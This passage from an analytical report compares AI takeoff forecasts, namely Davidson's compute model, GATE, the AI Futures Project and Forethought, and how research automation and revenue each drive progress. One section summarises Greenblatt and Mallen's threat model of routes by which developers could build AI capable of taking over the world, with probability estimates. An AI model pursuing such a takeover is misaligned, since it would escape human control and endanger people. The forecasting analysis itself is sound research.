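In a report for Open Philanthropy, Davidson estimated how long it would take to get from AI that could readily do 20 percent of the world's cognitive work to AI that could do all of it. He weighted each task by its economic value in 2020. AI can "readily" do a task if businesses would profit from handing it to AI and could reorganise their work to do so within a year.

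His calculation starts from the largest training run in the world at each point in time:

effective compute = quality of algorithms × computing power per dollar × dollars spent

Each level of effective compute corresponds to a share of cognitive tasks that AI can do. Davidson's best guess was that training AI to do 20 percent of these tasks would take 10^32 arithmetic operations with 2020 algorithms, and that training it to do all of them would take 10^36, which is 10,000 times as many. The evidence for this factor was thin. He estimated it at about 100 from the link between brain size and IQ in people, and at about 100,000 from the improvement between GPT-2 and GPT-3. He thought any factor from 10 to 100,000,000 was plausible.

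AI then does its share of the tasks in producing goods and services, in chip research, and in algorithm research. Each activity has its own equation, and the *Description of the Full Takeoff Model* explains that the results determine how much capital, compute and automation the world has in the next time step. The two research equations represent the research loop. The equation for goods and services represents part of the revenue loop, because a richer world spends more on training runs.

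### How automation speeds up research

The longer *Takeoff speeds report* sets out a simple version of the equation for research on algorithms:

research effort = L^(1 − f) × C^f

Here *L* is the number of human researchers, *C* is the effective compute used to run AI for research, and *f* is the share of research tasks that AI does. As *f* rises from zero to one, research effort goes from depending only on people to depending only on AI.

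Better algorithms raise research effort in two ways. They increase the effective compute of the next training run, so the next model can do more of the tasks and *f* rises. They also let the same chips run more AI workers, so *C* rises. More effort then improves the algorithms again. Davidson assumed that each doubling of cumulative research effort would bring 1.25 doublings of algorithmic efficiency. Data on image recognition had suggested 2.5, but he halved the figure because he expected slower progress on general AI than on a task with such a clear test.

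Suppose that each year the number of researchers grows by 28 percent and the compute that runs AI grows 2.7-fold, roughly as Davidson assumed. Research effort then grows by 28 percent a year if people do all the tasks, and by about 55 percent if AI does a quarter of them (1.28^0.75 × 2.7^0.25). Davidson estimated that AI would start to matter more than the growing number of people once it did about a quarter of the tasks, but he suspected that bottlenecks would delay this until it did perhaps 35 percent.

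The equation for chip research is similar, except that physical equipment, which AI can't replace, has a fixed weight of 30 percent. The delay is also longer, because a better chip design helps only after the chips are manufactured, while a better algorithm works immediately on all existing chips. But Davidson's data implied that each doubling of research effort on chips yields roughly five doublings of computing power per dollar.

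The full model adds bottlenecks from the tasks that people still do. As with a single researcher's job, automating a share *x* of the tasks multiplies output by at least 1 ÷ (1 − *x*). AI can also do far more of the automated tasks than people did, but with diminishing returns. On Davidson's best guess, both effects together multiply output by at most 1 ÷ (1 − *x*)³.

| Share of tasks automated | Smallest gain in output | Largest gain in output |
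|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1.25× | 2× |
| 50% | 2× | 8× |
| 75% | 4× | 64× |

The same arithmetic applies to research effort and to world output. For research it describes only the immediate gain, which then wears off.

### A switch for spending

Davidson set spending on AI by assumption instead of calculating it from AI's sales. He assumed that governments, investors and large companies would "wake up" to AI's potential once it could readily do about 6 percent of all cognitive work, although a note in the same report gives 3 percent. From then on, spending follows growth rates that he based partly on how fast countries had expanded munitions production in wartime and how long it takes to build a chip factory. He noted that the money could come from AI companies reinvesting their revenue or from outside investors impressed by demonstrations, and said he had modelled neither in detail.

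After the wake-up, spending on chips worldwide doubles about every three years. Davidson says the largest training run's share of the world's chips triples each year, though the growth rate he gives is closer to a doubling. Growth in spending on chip research rises from about 4 percent a year to 17 percent. The benefits arrive slowly because progress depends on the total research done so far, which is growing at only about 10 percent a year even eight years later.

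Excluding AI's own contribution, these rates imply that increased spending initially accounts for nearly two thirds of the growth in effective compute, with better chips and algorithms accounting for the rest. Spending's share falls below a third once the largest training run cannot use a larger fraction of the world's chips, a limit Davidson put at around 10 percent of world computing power. He expected that a 10- to 100-fold increase in the size of the largest run would still be possible around 2030. In an extreme case, one buyer could make the largest run a hundred times bigger by buying most of a year's output from Nvidia or TSMC.

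OpenAI and Anthropic later used the same headroom to outbid other buyers for chips. Davidson left out the effect of such bidding on chip prices, and that effect was significant in early 2026.

Spending can also rise because AI makes the world richer. In the model, spending on the largest training run is a share of world output, so if AI raises world growth from 3 to 7 percent a year, that spending also grows four percentage points faster. Unlike the wake-up, this feedback is continuous, but Davidson estimated that it would become significant only when AI had automated about 45 percent of cognitive tasks, compared with 25 percent for AI's effect on research. He also assumed that research tasks are somewhat easier to automate than others, so AI that could do 20 percent of the economy's work might already do 40 percent of the research. The research loop therefore becomes important in his model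 well before growing wealth does.

### What his results and sensitivity tests show

When the results were produced, the largest known training run had used about 3 × 10^24 operations, and Davidson estimated the whole market for AI chips at about $20 billion a year.

| Version of the calculation | Years from 20% to 100% of tasks |
|---|---|
| Simple calculation with rising human investment only | 8 |
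| Full model with rising human investment only | 12 |
| Full model with AI automation | 5 |
| Median of 10,000 simulations with varied assumptions | 3 |

Automation reduced the time from 12 years to 5, but the research loop alone didn't cause this reduction, because automation also raises world output. The same problem affects Davidson's comparison with an earlier forecast by Cotra, which also estimated when enough compute would be available to train very capable AI. Davidson's date for AI that could do all cognitive work was about six years earlier because he expected early AI to speed up chip research, algorithms and the economy, and about another two years earlier because he expected the share of world output spent on training to grow faster. The six years include the effects of both loops, which Davidson did not separate.

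He also tested which assumptions mattered most by moving each one from a cautious to an aggressive value while holding the others fixed. The compute needed for full automation had the largest effect on the length of the takeoff, followed by the size of the gap between 20 and 100 percent automation. Four assumptions about research came next:

- how much extra researchers duplicate each other's work
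- how far research effort improves algorithms
- how much easier research is to automate than other work
- how strongly the tasks left to people hold research back

Seventh was how far a model can make up for less training by thinking for longer. Investment growth did not make the list.

That is only weak evidence for the research loop, because the test was a poor way to compare the two. The takeoff begins at 20 percent automation, long after the wake-up, so the test largely missed the effect of when investors arrive. The ranking also depends on how uncertain Davidson was about each number. He thought spending on software research would probably grow by 15 to 40 percent a year, whereas his estimates of the compute needed for full automation ranged over many powers of ten. Most importantly, the model has no number for how strongly a developer's budget responds to its sales, so he couldn't vary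 it. Epoch AI, which programmed the model and ran the simulations, calls the exercise "a superficial sensitivity analysis" in *An Interactive Model of AI Takeoff Speeds*, which accompanied the report.

Many of Davidson's inputs now look too cautious. By the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic alone was spending on compute at twice the annual rate he had given for the entire AI chip market. He assumed that algorithmic efficiency would double every two and a half years, while the GPT-2 example from Cunningham and colleagues implies about 2.5-fold growth a year. His median date for AI that could do all cognitive work was 2043, and faster growth in compute and algorithmic efficiency would make that date earlier.

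The wake-up threshold may also have been too high. By Davidson's conversion, 6 percent of the world's cognitive work is worth about $3 trillion a year. OpenAI and Anthropic together had annualized revenue of only $105 billion in August 2026, yet their compute spending had been growing three- to fourfold a year. The comparison is rough, because the threshold concerns what AI could readily do, and businesses may be far from using all of it. But investors evidently funded this growth before sales reached trillions of dollars.

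### GATE's planner

GATE, short for Growth and AI Transition Endogenous, has no wake-up switch. In *GATE* (2025), a planner for the world economy divides each year's output between consumption and investment. The planner wants to make the present value of everything people will consume as high as possible, and invests in AI if that serves the goal better than building more ordinary capital, such as factories. This produces a single large loop:

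investment → effective compute → automated tasks → output → investment

The planner can buy chips, chip factories and data centres, and pay for research on chips and algorithms. Expanding very quickly costs extra. The resulting effective compute trains and runs AI. More training lets AI do a wider range of tasks, and more compute to run it lets more "digital workers" do each task. Digital workers, people and capital together produce the world's output, and the planner reinvests part of the additional output in AI.

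In GATE, spending drives research, with diminishing returns as ideas get harder to find. AI speeds up research only indirectly, by making the world rich enough to pay for more of it. The model cannot represent a developer whose models double the speed of its own researchers while the rest of the economy hardly changes. For this reason, *AI and explosive growth redux* (Potlogea and Ho, 2025) describes a software-driven intelligence explosion as impossible in GATE. Algorithms could improve by several powers of ten in a year only if the whole economy grew by roughly 1,000 percent.

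GATE is therefore of little use for judging which loop adds more, because it includes a worldwide version of the revenue loop but leaves out most of the research loop. It is more useful for seeing how strongly spending could respond if investors took all of AI's future benefits into account.

With GATE's default settings, the best level of AI investment for 2025 was $25 trillion, about 24 percent of world output and 50 times the $500 billion planned for Stargate, OpenAI's data-centre project. The model's planner invests this heavily to bring forward the day when AI can do all the work for which the world now pays workers about $50 trillion a year. World output then grows by 23 percent in 2027. Potlogea and Ho, who worked on GATE, call this "extremely unlikely".

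Growth is so fast because chips can multiply digital workers much more quickly than the human population grows. Tasks that AI can't do hold output back, but less than the team had expected. Growth can pass 20 percent a year when AI has automated only 30 percent of tasks. Growth above 30 percent a year, which economists in this debate call explosive, requires automating roughly 50 to 70 percent of tasks.

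### Attempts to restrain it

The team built three optional additions to make the model's behaviour more realistic:

- Developers receive only part of the benefit of their research, so they do less of it.
- Investors don't know how much work AI will ever be able to do. In the version that Potlogea and Ho tested, they give even odds to a limit of 30 percent and to full automation.
- Workers who lose their tasks to AI can't move to other tasks, so the remaining human work becomes a tighter bottleneck.

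With all three switched on, growth still reaches 12 percent a year when AI has automated 40 percent of tasks. That is about as fast as the fastest-growing East Asian economies of the twentieth century. Growth becomes explosive around full automation.

The effect on spending matters more for the revenue loop. The research addition barely changed first-year investment, but adding uncertainty reduced it from 24 to about 15 percent of world output, which is still around $16 trillion. Epoch AI's more recent figure for actual spending on AI chips and data centres is perhaps $1 trillion in 2027.

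Potlogea and Ho could not fully explain why real investors spend so much less. They mention future regulation, taxes on unusually high profits, the difficulty of automating physical work, and the possibility that GATE is wrong in ways investors can see. They also regard the gap as some evidence that the world invests too little in AI, but it is at least as good a reason to doubt that a planner can represent investors' behavior. The research addition discounts only the benefits of research, so the planner still counts all of consumers' gains from AI's work, including those no company could charge for.

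Potlogea and Ho report criticism of GATE from both sides. Sceptics say it leaves out the slow spread of new technology, the need for robots to do manual work, and the market power of large companies. Some AI researchers think it is too conservative because AI in the model can't improve its own algorithms without a much larger economy. GATE also leaves out productivity growth from research outside AI. Epoch AI tells users that the results depend on the model's assumptions and are not Epoch AI's own forecasts, and that the numbers are much less reliable than the general patterns. The software that searches for the best investment plan may also not work properly with some settings.

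The economist Ben Golub reviewed the model for Epoch AI and recommended publication. He thought its treatment of technology could become a benchmark for economists, and particularly liked that in the model better algorithms improve every existing chip, while better hardware improves only new ones. His one real disagreement was with describing labour as something the world can accumulate through digital workers. He argues that the world accumulates algorithms, software and chips, and can switch on or off the workers that run on them as needed.

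Some of Golub's other criticisms affect the results more. GATE uses a fixed number for how strongly human and AI work depend on each other. Golub expects that relationship to change, because AI that begins by doing routine tasks for experienced people may later supervise or replace them. He also found the trade-off between training AI and running it unclear. In GATE, a larger model may need less extra compute for a difficult task, but developers usually charge the most per token for their largest models. The higher price may partly recover the cost of training, or larger models may solve problems in fewer steps. Golub wanted the paper to state which of these it assumed.

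Golub's most important point for the revenue loop is that companies in a market may invest differently from a planner. They may invest too little because they ignore benefits to others, or too much because they ignore harms to others. In a market where the winner takes most of the profits, they may spend heavily just to get ahead. He suggested adding taxes and subsidies to the model to see how much such distortions change its path.

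### A company is not an economy

A whole economy can put any gain in wealth toward more AI, but a company can reinvest only what its customers pay and its investors provide. While AI is a small part of the economy, using world output as a substitute for a developer's income therefore makes the revenue loop look far too weak. OpenAI and Anthropic's $105 billion of annualized revenue is about 0.1 percent of world output. If AI raised world output by that much, training budgets in Davidson's model would rise by 0.1 percent, apart from any effect of the wake-up. Anthropic, meanwhile, was spending almost 60 percent of its revenue on compute and quadrupling that spending each year. Its sales already matter a great deal, so the 45 percent automation that Davidson estimated for his economic feedback is not a guide to when one developer's sales begin to matter.

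The error can reverse as AI spreads. Suppose AI does work worth $10 trillion a year to customers, but competition between developers keeps their combined sales to $2 trillion. The planner in GATE would weigh the full $10 trillion when deciding how much to invest, while the developers would have to raise anything beyond their $2 trillion in sales from investors. The three-part condition counts only how a developer's budget responds to capability, so neither world output nor the planner's spending can be used to measure that response.

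A model of the whole economy also leaves out the period in which one developer can outbid others for chips and so grow faster than the world's chip supply. It doesn't show what happens when a developer runs short of money, either. If the model's planner overestimates AI's value, people consume a little less than they could have, whereas a developer that overestimates its sales may be unable to pay its suppliers.

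These models also leave out the connection between the loops inside a developer. GATE's planner divides compute between training AI and running it, but a model that helps only the developer's own staff would have little value in GATE. A real developer might have reason to move chips from customers to researchers for such a model. Davidson does let AI work on research, and after the wake-up he assigns up to a fifth of the world's compute to running AI for software research. But he chose that share in advance, so it does not depend on what the chips could have earned from customers.

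Both models still cover how fast the world's chip supply can grow once a developer can no longer get more chips by outbidding other buyers, and whether AI has made the rest of the economy rich enough to pay for that growth. A single company's accounts can't cover either.

### The case for broad automation

Epoch AI's *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D* (2025) uses economic data to argue against the common belief that AI will change the world mainly by doing research. It starts from the small share of measured economic growth that comes from research. US output per hour of work grew about 1.9 percent a year from 1988 to 2022.

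| Source of US labour productivity growth, 1988–2022 | Percentage points a year | Share of the total |
|---|---|---|
| More capital for each worker | about 0.95 | 50% |
| Research paid for by companies | 0.2 | 10% |
| Research paid for by government | 0.2 | 10% |
| Everything else, including better management and learning on the job | about 0.55 | 30% |

Research therefore accounts for about 20 percent of the growth. American spending is split similarly, with about $5 trillion a year going to capital and $1 trillion to private research.

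Ordinary labour is a much larger target for automation than research. A one percent increase in labour raises US output by about 0.6 percent, which the essay estimates is around five times the effect of a one percent increase in research. The US also spends about 20 times as much on all labour as on research labour. Even if research is responsible for all the productivity growth that labour and capital can't explain, as some economists assume, Epoch AI calculates that one percent more research spending would raise output by only 0.3 percent, half the figure for labour.

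Companies also have a reason to use AI outside research, because rivals and customers receive much of the benefit of their research. Epoch AI expects AI developers to earn most of their revenue from AI that does everyday work, such as operating office software.

The essay also disputes the idea that AI will automate research before other jobs. Medical scientists, for example, have to handle toxic materials, prepare tissue samples and direct studies. Epoch AI judged that an AI could do only six of the 14 tasks in a standard description of the job by reasoning and writing alone, and only one of the five most important. By the time AI can do the whole job, it should also be able to do many jobs that are more routine, so the public would see large-scale automation well before AI had taken over science.

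Epoch AI expects that automating AI research alone would not accelerate progress for long, because experiments need chips. If people and experiments substituted for each other as poorly in AI research as labour and capital do in American manufacturing, an acceleration on a fixed stock of chips would end before algorithms had become ten times as efficient. Epoch AI also points out that earlier programming tools automated a good deal of research work without dramatically accelerating progress.

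### How far AI research is an exception

The 20 percent figure probably understates research's contribution, because firms buy some new machines only after research has made them worth buying. If labour's elasticity is 0.6, a lasting gain of 0.4 points a year from research eventually supports about 0.67 points of productivity growth (0.4 ÷ 0.6), once firms have added the accompanying capital. That would be 35 percent of the total, so most of the growth would still come from other causes.

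A stronger reply is that AI research may not resemble the research in these data. In the essay, Epoch AI concedes that AI research might be unusual in that effort can replace experiments well enough for a runaway acceleration, but considers this unlikely. AI researchers also run their experiments on computers, so their work lacks many of the physical tasks that protect a medical scientist's job. A developer can immediately use a new algorithm to improve its product and cut its costs, and it may keep some of the benefit until rivals find the same method.

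Davidson expected nearly the opposite order of automation from the essay. He thought AI would do research on AI and chips somewhat earlier than other work, partly because developers need not wait for cautious customers or regulators before using AI themselves. Allowing for this possibility reduced the median takeoff in his simulations from about four years to three. Neither he nor Epoch AI had direct evidence about the whole range of tasks, but coding, which is a large part of AI research, has since turned out to be among the first kinds of work that AI does well. The essay's argument about medical scientists concerns when AI can do an entire research job, but partial help can speed up AI research long before then.

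The essay calls the benefits of earlier tools marginal, but the evidence on them predates METR's findings at Anthropic. A doubled pace is hard to call marginal, though one developer's experience doesn't show that such an acceleration can last.

Even if the essay is right about value, that doesn't show which loop contributes more to capability. Economic value is what people gain from AI's work, which depends on how many people use it and what they would pay, whereas capability growth depends on what developers do to the next model. A few thousand researchers earn a negligible share of the world's wages, but a method they discover can improve every later model. Automating their work could therefore contribute a great deal to AI progress even if it directly adds little to world output.

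The essay does strengthen one part of the case for the revenue loop. If AI is most valuable in ordinary work across the economy, developers have a very large market to sell to, and those sales can pay for chips. Epoch AI goes further and predicts that progress will come mainly from scaling compute infrastructure. The 20 percent figure does not establish that prediction, which depends on how much researchers can achieve without more chips. The essay acknowledges that it has no good estimate of this for AI.

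## Forecasting models in which compute growth is given and research speeds up

Davidson's model and GATE both let spending on AI respond to what AI can do. The AI Futures Project, which wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, and Forethought leave that response out. The AI Futures Project takes a fixed forecast of the leading developer's compute as an input, and Forethought holds the number of chips constant. In both cases, better AI speeds up research but doesn't increase spending on chips.

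Taking compute growth as given makes the research loop much easier to study, but it leaves the revenue loop implicit in the compute forecast. For example, AI 2027's *Compute Forecast* projected that the leading company's compute would grow 3.4-fold a year through 2027, because the world's AI compute would grow 2.25-fold and the leader's share 1.5-fold. A company needs money from customers or investors to take a growing share of the world's chips, so the factor of 1.5 rests on substantial assumptions about revenue. But once a modeller fixes that factor, it stays the same regardless of how well the simulated AI sells.

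### How the AI Futures model works

*AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (December 2025) introduced the group's current model. Two of its milestones on the way to full automation are the *Automated Coder*, which could replace a leading developer's entire programming staff, and the *Superhuman AI Researcher*, which could replace the developer's human researchers as well. The account below follows a summary of the equations that a reader posted under the announcement after discussing the model with two of its developers for about an hour.

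The calculation starts from outside forecasts of the leading developer's compute and human staff. Fixed percentages of the compute go to training, experiments and running AI coders. Effective compute then determines the share of coding tasks that AI can do, which rises along an S-shaped curve. The group originally set this curve by extrapolating the trend in METR's *time horizon* to the level it thought an Automated Coder would need. A model's time horizon is the length of programming task it can complete at a given success rate, measured by how long the task takes a person.

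The coding tasks still done by people limit how much automation can help. With the default settings, automating a share *x* of the tasks multiplies coding labour by at most 1 ÷ (1 − *x*)^1.5, even with unlimited AI labour on the automated tasks. The model then takes roughly the square root of that gain, because many coders working in parallel achieve less than a few very fast ones.

| Share of coding tasks automated | Largest gain in coding labour | Equivalent gain in coders' speed |
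|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2.8× | 1.7× |
| 75% | 8× | 2.8× |
| 90% | 32× | 5.6× |

These bottlenecks are tighter than Davidson's, which would allow a 64-fold gain at 75 percent.

Faster coders can run more experiments, but only if there are chips to run them on. The model's developers are very unsure how much this matters: they estimate that infinitely fast coding would speed up research by somewhere between 2 and 201 times. Research also depends on *research taste*, which means skill at choosing experiments and learning from them. By default, one of the best researchers in a thousand gets 3.7 times as much from an experiment as a median one. AI's taste improves with effective compute, and AI replaces each human researcher whose taste it surpasses. The last two equations are:

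research effort = research taste × rate of experiments

growth rate of algorithmic efficiency = research effort ÷ (algorithmic efficiency)^β

The exponent *β* measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. Higher efficiency raises effective compute, which improves AI's coding and research taste, and the calculation repeats. This completes the research loop, but no equation makes the supply of chips depend on AI capability.

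In most of the group's simulations, software supplies the majority of progress towards AI that can do almost everything. Human researchers and a growing supply of experiment compute account for much of that software progress, so its share doesn't measure how much AI contributes by speeding up research. With the settings preferred by Eli Lifland, one of the developers, AI help was making software research only 1.1 times as fast in December 2025.

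### What slower compute growth does to the dates

The best published evidence comes from the group's comparison with the model it had used for *AI 2027*. With median settings, the older model predicted a superhuman coder, a slightly stronger milestone than the Automated Coder, in January 2027. The new one predicted it in December 2031. The group divided the five-year difference as follows:

| Change to the model | Approximate delay |
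|---|---|
| Less effect from AI help before the milestone, including an allowance for ideas getting harder to find | 2 years |
| New estimates, mainly of how fast coding ability grows | 1 year |
| Slower growth in compute and human staff | 1 year |
| Counting experiment compute as an input to research | 1 year |

The third change combines compute with staff, so slower compute growth alone accounts for somewhat less than a year of the delay.

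A test in the discussion under the announcement supports the same conclusion. A reader noticed that one less favourable setting for coding progress lengthened the time from Automated Coder to superintelligence from 2.7 years to more than four. One of the developers suspected that this was because forecast compute grows more slowly in later years. To test this, the developer delayed the Automated Coder to about the start of 2040 in two different ways, and both times superintelligence followed four years and two months later. The developer added that a slower rise in coding efficiency could also explain part of the effect.

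A rough calculation shows how much compute growth could affect when a developer reaches a milestone before full automation. Suppose the milestone needs 10,000 times today's effective compute, research staff grow 2.5-fold a year, algorithmic efficiency grows in proportion to research effort, and AI doesn't help with the research. Using Greenblatt's exponents of 0.55 for labour and 0.45 for experiment compute, a developer whose compute grows 3.4-fold a year reaches the milestone in 4.0 years. If the developer can no longer increase its share of the world's chips, its compute grows 2.25-fold a year and it needs 5.5 years. AI help would shorten both times.

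*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) assumes an even closer link between compute and progress. It feeds OpenAI's own compute forecasts into a model where compute investment also drives progress in methods, so halving compute growth halves the growth of the time horizon. That rule would lengthen the wait in the example from 4.0 to 6.1 years. Within the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 model families, the logarithm of the time horizon rose roughly in line with the logarithm of training compute, but this shows only the effect of compute when methods stay the same. The paper assumes that software can't produce a self-sustaining acceleration, so it can't show whether AI researchers could make up for slower compute growth.

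METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) tests a different part of the AI Futures model by removing much of the detail, and the conclusions largely hold. At current rates of growth in compute and algorithmic efficiency, AI would do more than 99 percent of AI research tasks by 2035, and research output would be 300 to 3,000 times higher. The date depends most on how quickly ideas get harder to find and how quickly automation follows effective compute. The agreement between the two models is reassuring about the research loop, but both assume that compute will keep growing.

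### Revenue enters the model, but not as money

The group's forecasts changed several times in 2026. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Daniel Kokotajlo's median date for an Automated Coder from late 2029 to mid-2028, mainly because of new time-horizon results. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, August 2026) added two other ways to estimate how much effective compute reaching that milestone would take.

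One of them extrapolates how much AI speeds up programmers. Kokotajlo's median estimates were that AI made programmers twice as fast, that the speed-up minus 1 doubled every five months, and that an Automated Coder would correspond to a 20-fold speed-up. The speed-up minus 1 must therefore rise from 1 to 19, which takes a little over four doublings, or about 21 months.

The other method fits a curve that predicts the leading developer's revenue from its ECI score. Revenue had grown tenfold for every 15 points. The group extends the curve to the revenue it would expect when an Automated Coder arrives. All three methods gave similar dates, which made the group somewhat more confident.

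The update uses the revenue curve to measure AI progress and describes no way for that revenue to buy chips. The curve still gives a rough idea of how large the omitted effect could be. Suppose AI in one simulated run is 5 points ahead of AI in another. The developer in the faster run would earn 2.2 times as much, but the compute forecast would not rise to match. At 6.5 points per *e*-fold of training compute, 2.2 times as much compute would add another 5 points and double the lead.

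That result is much too large, because it assumes that capability causes all revenue growth and that a developer's working chips grow in proportion to its sales. The AI Futures Project warns that sales also depend on profit margins and on how much compute serves customers, and it expects revenue growth to slow to five- to sevenfold a year. If revenue grows sixfold while the index gains 15 points, and capability causes half of that growth, the first round of extra compute would add about 2 points once the chips arrived, equal to seven weeks of progress at the recent pace.

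The August version also made the simulated developer train a new model before it could benefit from better methods. This reduced the chance of a very fast acceleration and let the group estimate how policies that reduce compute would affect progress. The compute forecast had not changed since December, and Brendan Halstead, another of the developers, had come to expect more spending than it assumed.

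In November, all the forecasters came to expect a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027, assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown, because Lifland and colleagues had inferred a 1.7-fold speed-up from METR's assessment of Anthropic. Kokotajlo, the most bullish of them, had previously given even odds of reaching the milestone before 2029. New evidence about the research loop alone can therefore change the model's dates substantially, at least if METR's estimate is right.

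### Forethought's frozen chips

Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) starts when AI can do all AI research and holds hardware constant from then on to test whether better software alone could keep progress accelerating. If it could, the years needed to build chip factories would not prevent an intelligence explosion. Forethought expects that new chips would in fact keep arriving, which makes an explosion more likely than its calculation implies.

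Forethought estimates the current pace of software progress from two imperfect measures. The compute needed to train a language model to a given standard had halved about every eight months, but that figure leaves out improvements made after the main training. The cost of running a model of given quality had halved every 3.6 months, but that decline also reflects cheaper hardware and thinner profit margins. Forethought estimates that efficiency doubles every six months and concludes that software has probably been improving faster than research effort has grown.

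Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be* turns the argument into simulations. Each run draws three numbers from wide ranges.

| Parameter | Range |
|---|---|
| Initial speed-up in software progress, compared with 2020–2024 | 2× to 32×, median 8× |
| *r*, the doublings of software for each doubling of total research effort | 0.4 to 3.6, median 1.2 |
| Efficiency gains left before software reaches its limits | 10^6 to 10^16 times |

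Progress speeds up after the initial jump if *r* is above one, and Forethought gives this a probability of about 60 percent. With a fixed stock of chips, AI research labour grows in proportion to software efficiency, so each doubling of efficiency takes 2^(1/*r* − 1) times as long as the last. At the median *r* of 1.2, each takes 11 percent less time. Starting from a six-month doubling time and an eightfold speed-up, the first doubling would take about three weeks, and software would be a million times as efficient after roughly six months. With an *r* of 0.4, each doubling would take 2.8 times as long as the last, and the third would again take six months. These examples leave out the time needed to train new models and any slowdown as software nears its efficiency limits.

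The AI Futures Project is less optimistic than Forethought about acceleration on fixed hardware. If only research taste improves after full automation, its median settings make each doubling of AI's contribution take about 20 percent longer than the last. The doublings get faster in 38 percent of its simulations. Forethought's calculation isn't equivalent, because it covers the whole software loop, including the further gains in coding that the AI Futures figure leaves out.

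Forethought's simulations represent everything that partial automation achieves with one number, the initial speed-up, but its research note on the transition covers the earlier years in more detail. Forethought expects the software feedback to start first. It also expects automation to be more sudden in software than in chip design or chip production, because software tasks are less varied, happen entirely on computers and already have plenty of data. The note gives very speculative estimates of a 2- to 20-fold speed-up in software over the transition. For chip design, the specialists it cites thought that an AI designer 100 times as fast as people might make hardware progress two to four times as fast over the following year.

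Forethought expects the smallest initial speed-up in chip production, partly because developers may already have quickly raised the share of chips used for AI training, which can't exceed 100 percent. Neither the note nor the simulations model a developer's sales, so they can't show how much compute the developer would have accumulated by the time AI could do all the research.

### Routes to fast progress without a research feedback

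Progress could also become very fast without a self-sustaining research loop. Greenblatt and Mallen ask whether developers could build AI capable of taking over the world before AI had helped raise chip production to more than ten times its trend. An explosion in software is one way this could happen. They list several others:

- Capability rises very quickly at the normal pace of software and hardware progress, because the next improvements happen to matter a great deal.
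- A developer earns enough revenue, or gives an impressive enough demonstration, to buy many more chips from existing production.
- A major new method opens up a large set of easy improvements.
- AI speeds up research once, without setting off further acceleration, and this is enough to reach the dangerous level.
- Secrecy or regulation holds back competitors, so even fairly slow progress is enough.

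The fourth route involves AI help with research, but that help doesn't have to be self-reinforcing. In the second route, the revenue loop or a burst of outside capital increases compute while people may still do most of the research. When Greenblatt and Mallen wrote, AI chips took up about 15 percent of TSMC's most advanced production. Converting the rest to AI chips would have increased the supply nearly sevenfold without a new factory. A model with a fixed compute path can't produce the second route, because even an impressive demonstration can't change the number of chips in it.

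If AI surpasses the best human experts before 2040, Greenblatt and Mallen think takeover-capable AI without such an expansion of chip production is about 75 percent likely to be feasible and 60 percent likely to happen. These are personal judgements about all the routes together, so they don't show whether buying chips or speeding up research matters more. Greenblatt and Mallen count a tenfold expansion as caused by AI only if AI's earnings and its direct work on chips could have produced it without speculative investment. That rule is stricter than this report's definition of the revenue loop, which also includes money that investors provide because current models sell.

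In the discussion under their essay, Greenblatt put the chance that a software-only acceleration is feasible at about even. He estimated that algorithmic efficiency had grown about 3.5-fold a year, while hardware grew fourfold and research labour, adjusted for quality and duplicated effort, grew 1.6-fold. Another participant corrected his arithmetic and calculated the return to labour on fixed hardware:

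*r* ≈ 0.6 × ln 3.5 ÷ (0.4 × ln 4 + 0.6 × ln 1.6) ≈ 0.9

This is just below the threshold of one, and fourfold growth in efficiency would bring it almost exactly there. Greenblatt accepted the correction but thought that doubling algorithmic efficiency might quadruple the useful labour from AI, since better algorithms also make each AI researcher more able. That would double the result to about 1.8. The same historical data can therefore put the result above or below one, depending on how much useful research labour a gain in algorithmic efficiency produces.

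### When a fixed path does little harm

Over the next year or so, treating compute growth as fixed is a reasonable simplification. Developers have already ordered most of the chips they will use, and if sales suddenly rise, they can add only what they can rent at short notice. The simplification is also reasonable if software progress accelerates very quickly, because new factories won't matter much if algorithms become a million times as efficient within six months.

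Assuming a fixed path for compute growth is also harmless once the leading developers use most of the world's AI compute, because extra sales would then mainly raise compute prices until new chip factories opened. Over several years, though, those sales would help pay for the factories.

Forecasts that fix compute growth in advance assume the same compute budget for the next AI model however good the current one is. This matters most when partial automation lasts for several years and developers can still outbid other buyers for compute. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* argues that investors facing bills of hundreds of billions of dollars will pay for some compute, see what the resulting products earn, and then decide whether to pay for more. The compute available three years from now therefore depends on how good next year's models are.

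Taking compute growth as given makes the range of forecasts too narrow. Model runs with fast progress should get more chips, which would speed them up further, and runs with slow progress should get fewer. The average forecast date could be too early or too late, depending on whether the compute forecast was too high or too low.

The forecasters partly correct by hand for feedbacks that their models leave out. In December, Lifland raised the probability of getting from an Automated Coder to superintelligence within three years from 43 to 60 percent, in large part because the model omits automation of chip production and the wider economy. In August, Halstead limited the time from an Automated Coder to AI that matches the best human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. The limit in each simulation was two years, five years, ten years or none, with equal probability. Both adjustments apply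 to the years after AI can do all the coding, and neither adds chips when the developer's current products sell well.

### How to switch off one loop at a time

The AI Futures Project can already simulate a "human-only" path, in which AI doesn't help researchers. Comparing this path with the normal run leaves out any progress that AI-accelerated research would add by increasing sales and so funding more compute, because both runs use the same compute forecast.

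Switching off the revenue loop is harder. Freezing all chips, as Forethought does, also removes the compute growth that investors and cheaper hardware would still have provided. Keeping the forecast path leaves the loop in place, because the forecast already includes the sales its makers expected. The right comparison needs a separate estimate of how much compute a developer would have had if its revenue, and the investment that revenue attracted, had not grown with capability.

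A model that could do this would need to predict sales from a developer's capability and its lead over rivals. It would also need rules for how investors respond to those sales, how much the next chip costs when several developers want it, and how long delivery takes. With it, a forecaster could hold AI's help to researchers at its starting level while sales respond to capability, and then do the reverse. A run with both responses switched off would show how much of the combined effect depends on the two loops running together.

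A model of both loops would also have to drop the fixed division of chips, so that a developer whose AI researchers suddenly became more useful could take chips from customers to run them. One reader asked why the AI Futures model didn't choose the best division. One of the modelers answered that "best" is hard to define, because a company that wanted the most capable model by the end of the year would spend all its compute on experiments until a certain date and all of it on training after that. A company with customers to serve could not do either. The model would have to weigh sales lost now against a better product later, and nobody has good data on how developers make that choice.

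## How far better algorithms depend on growing compute

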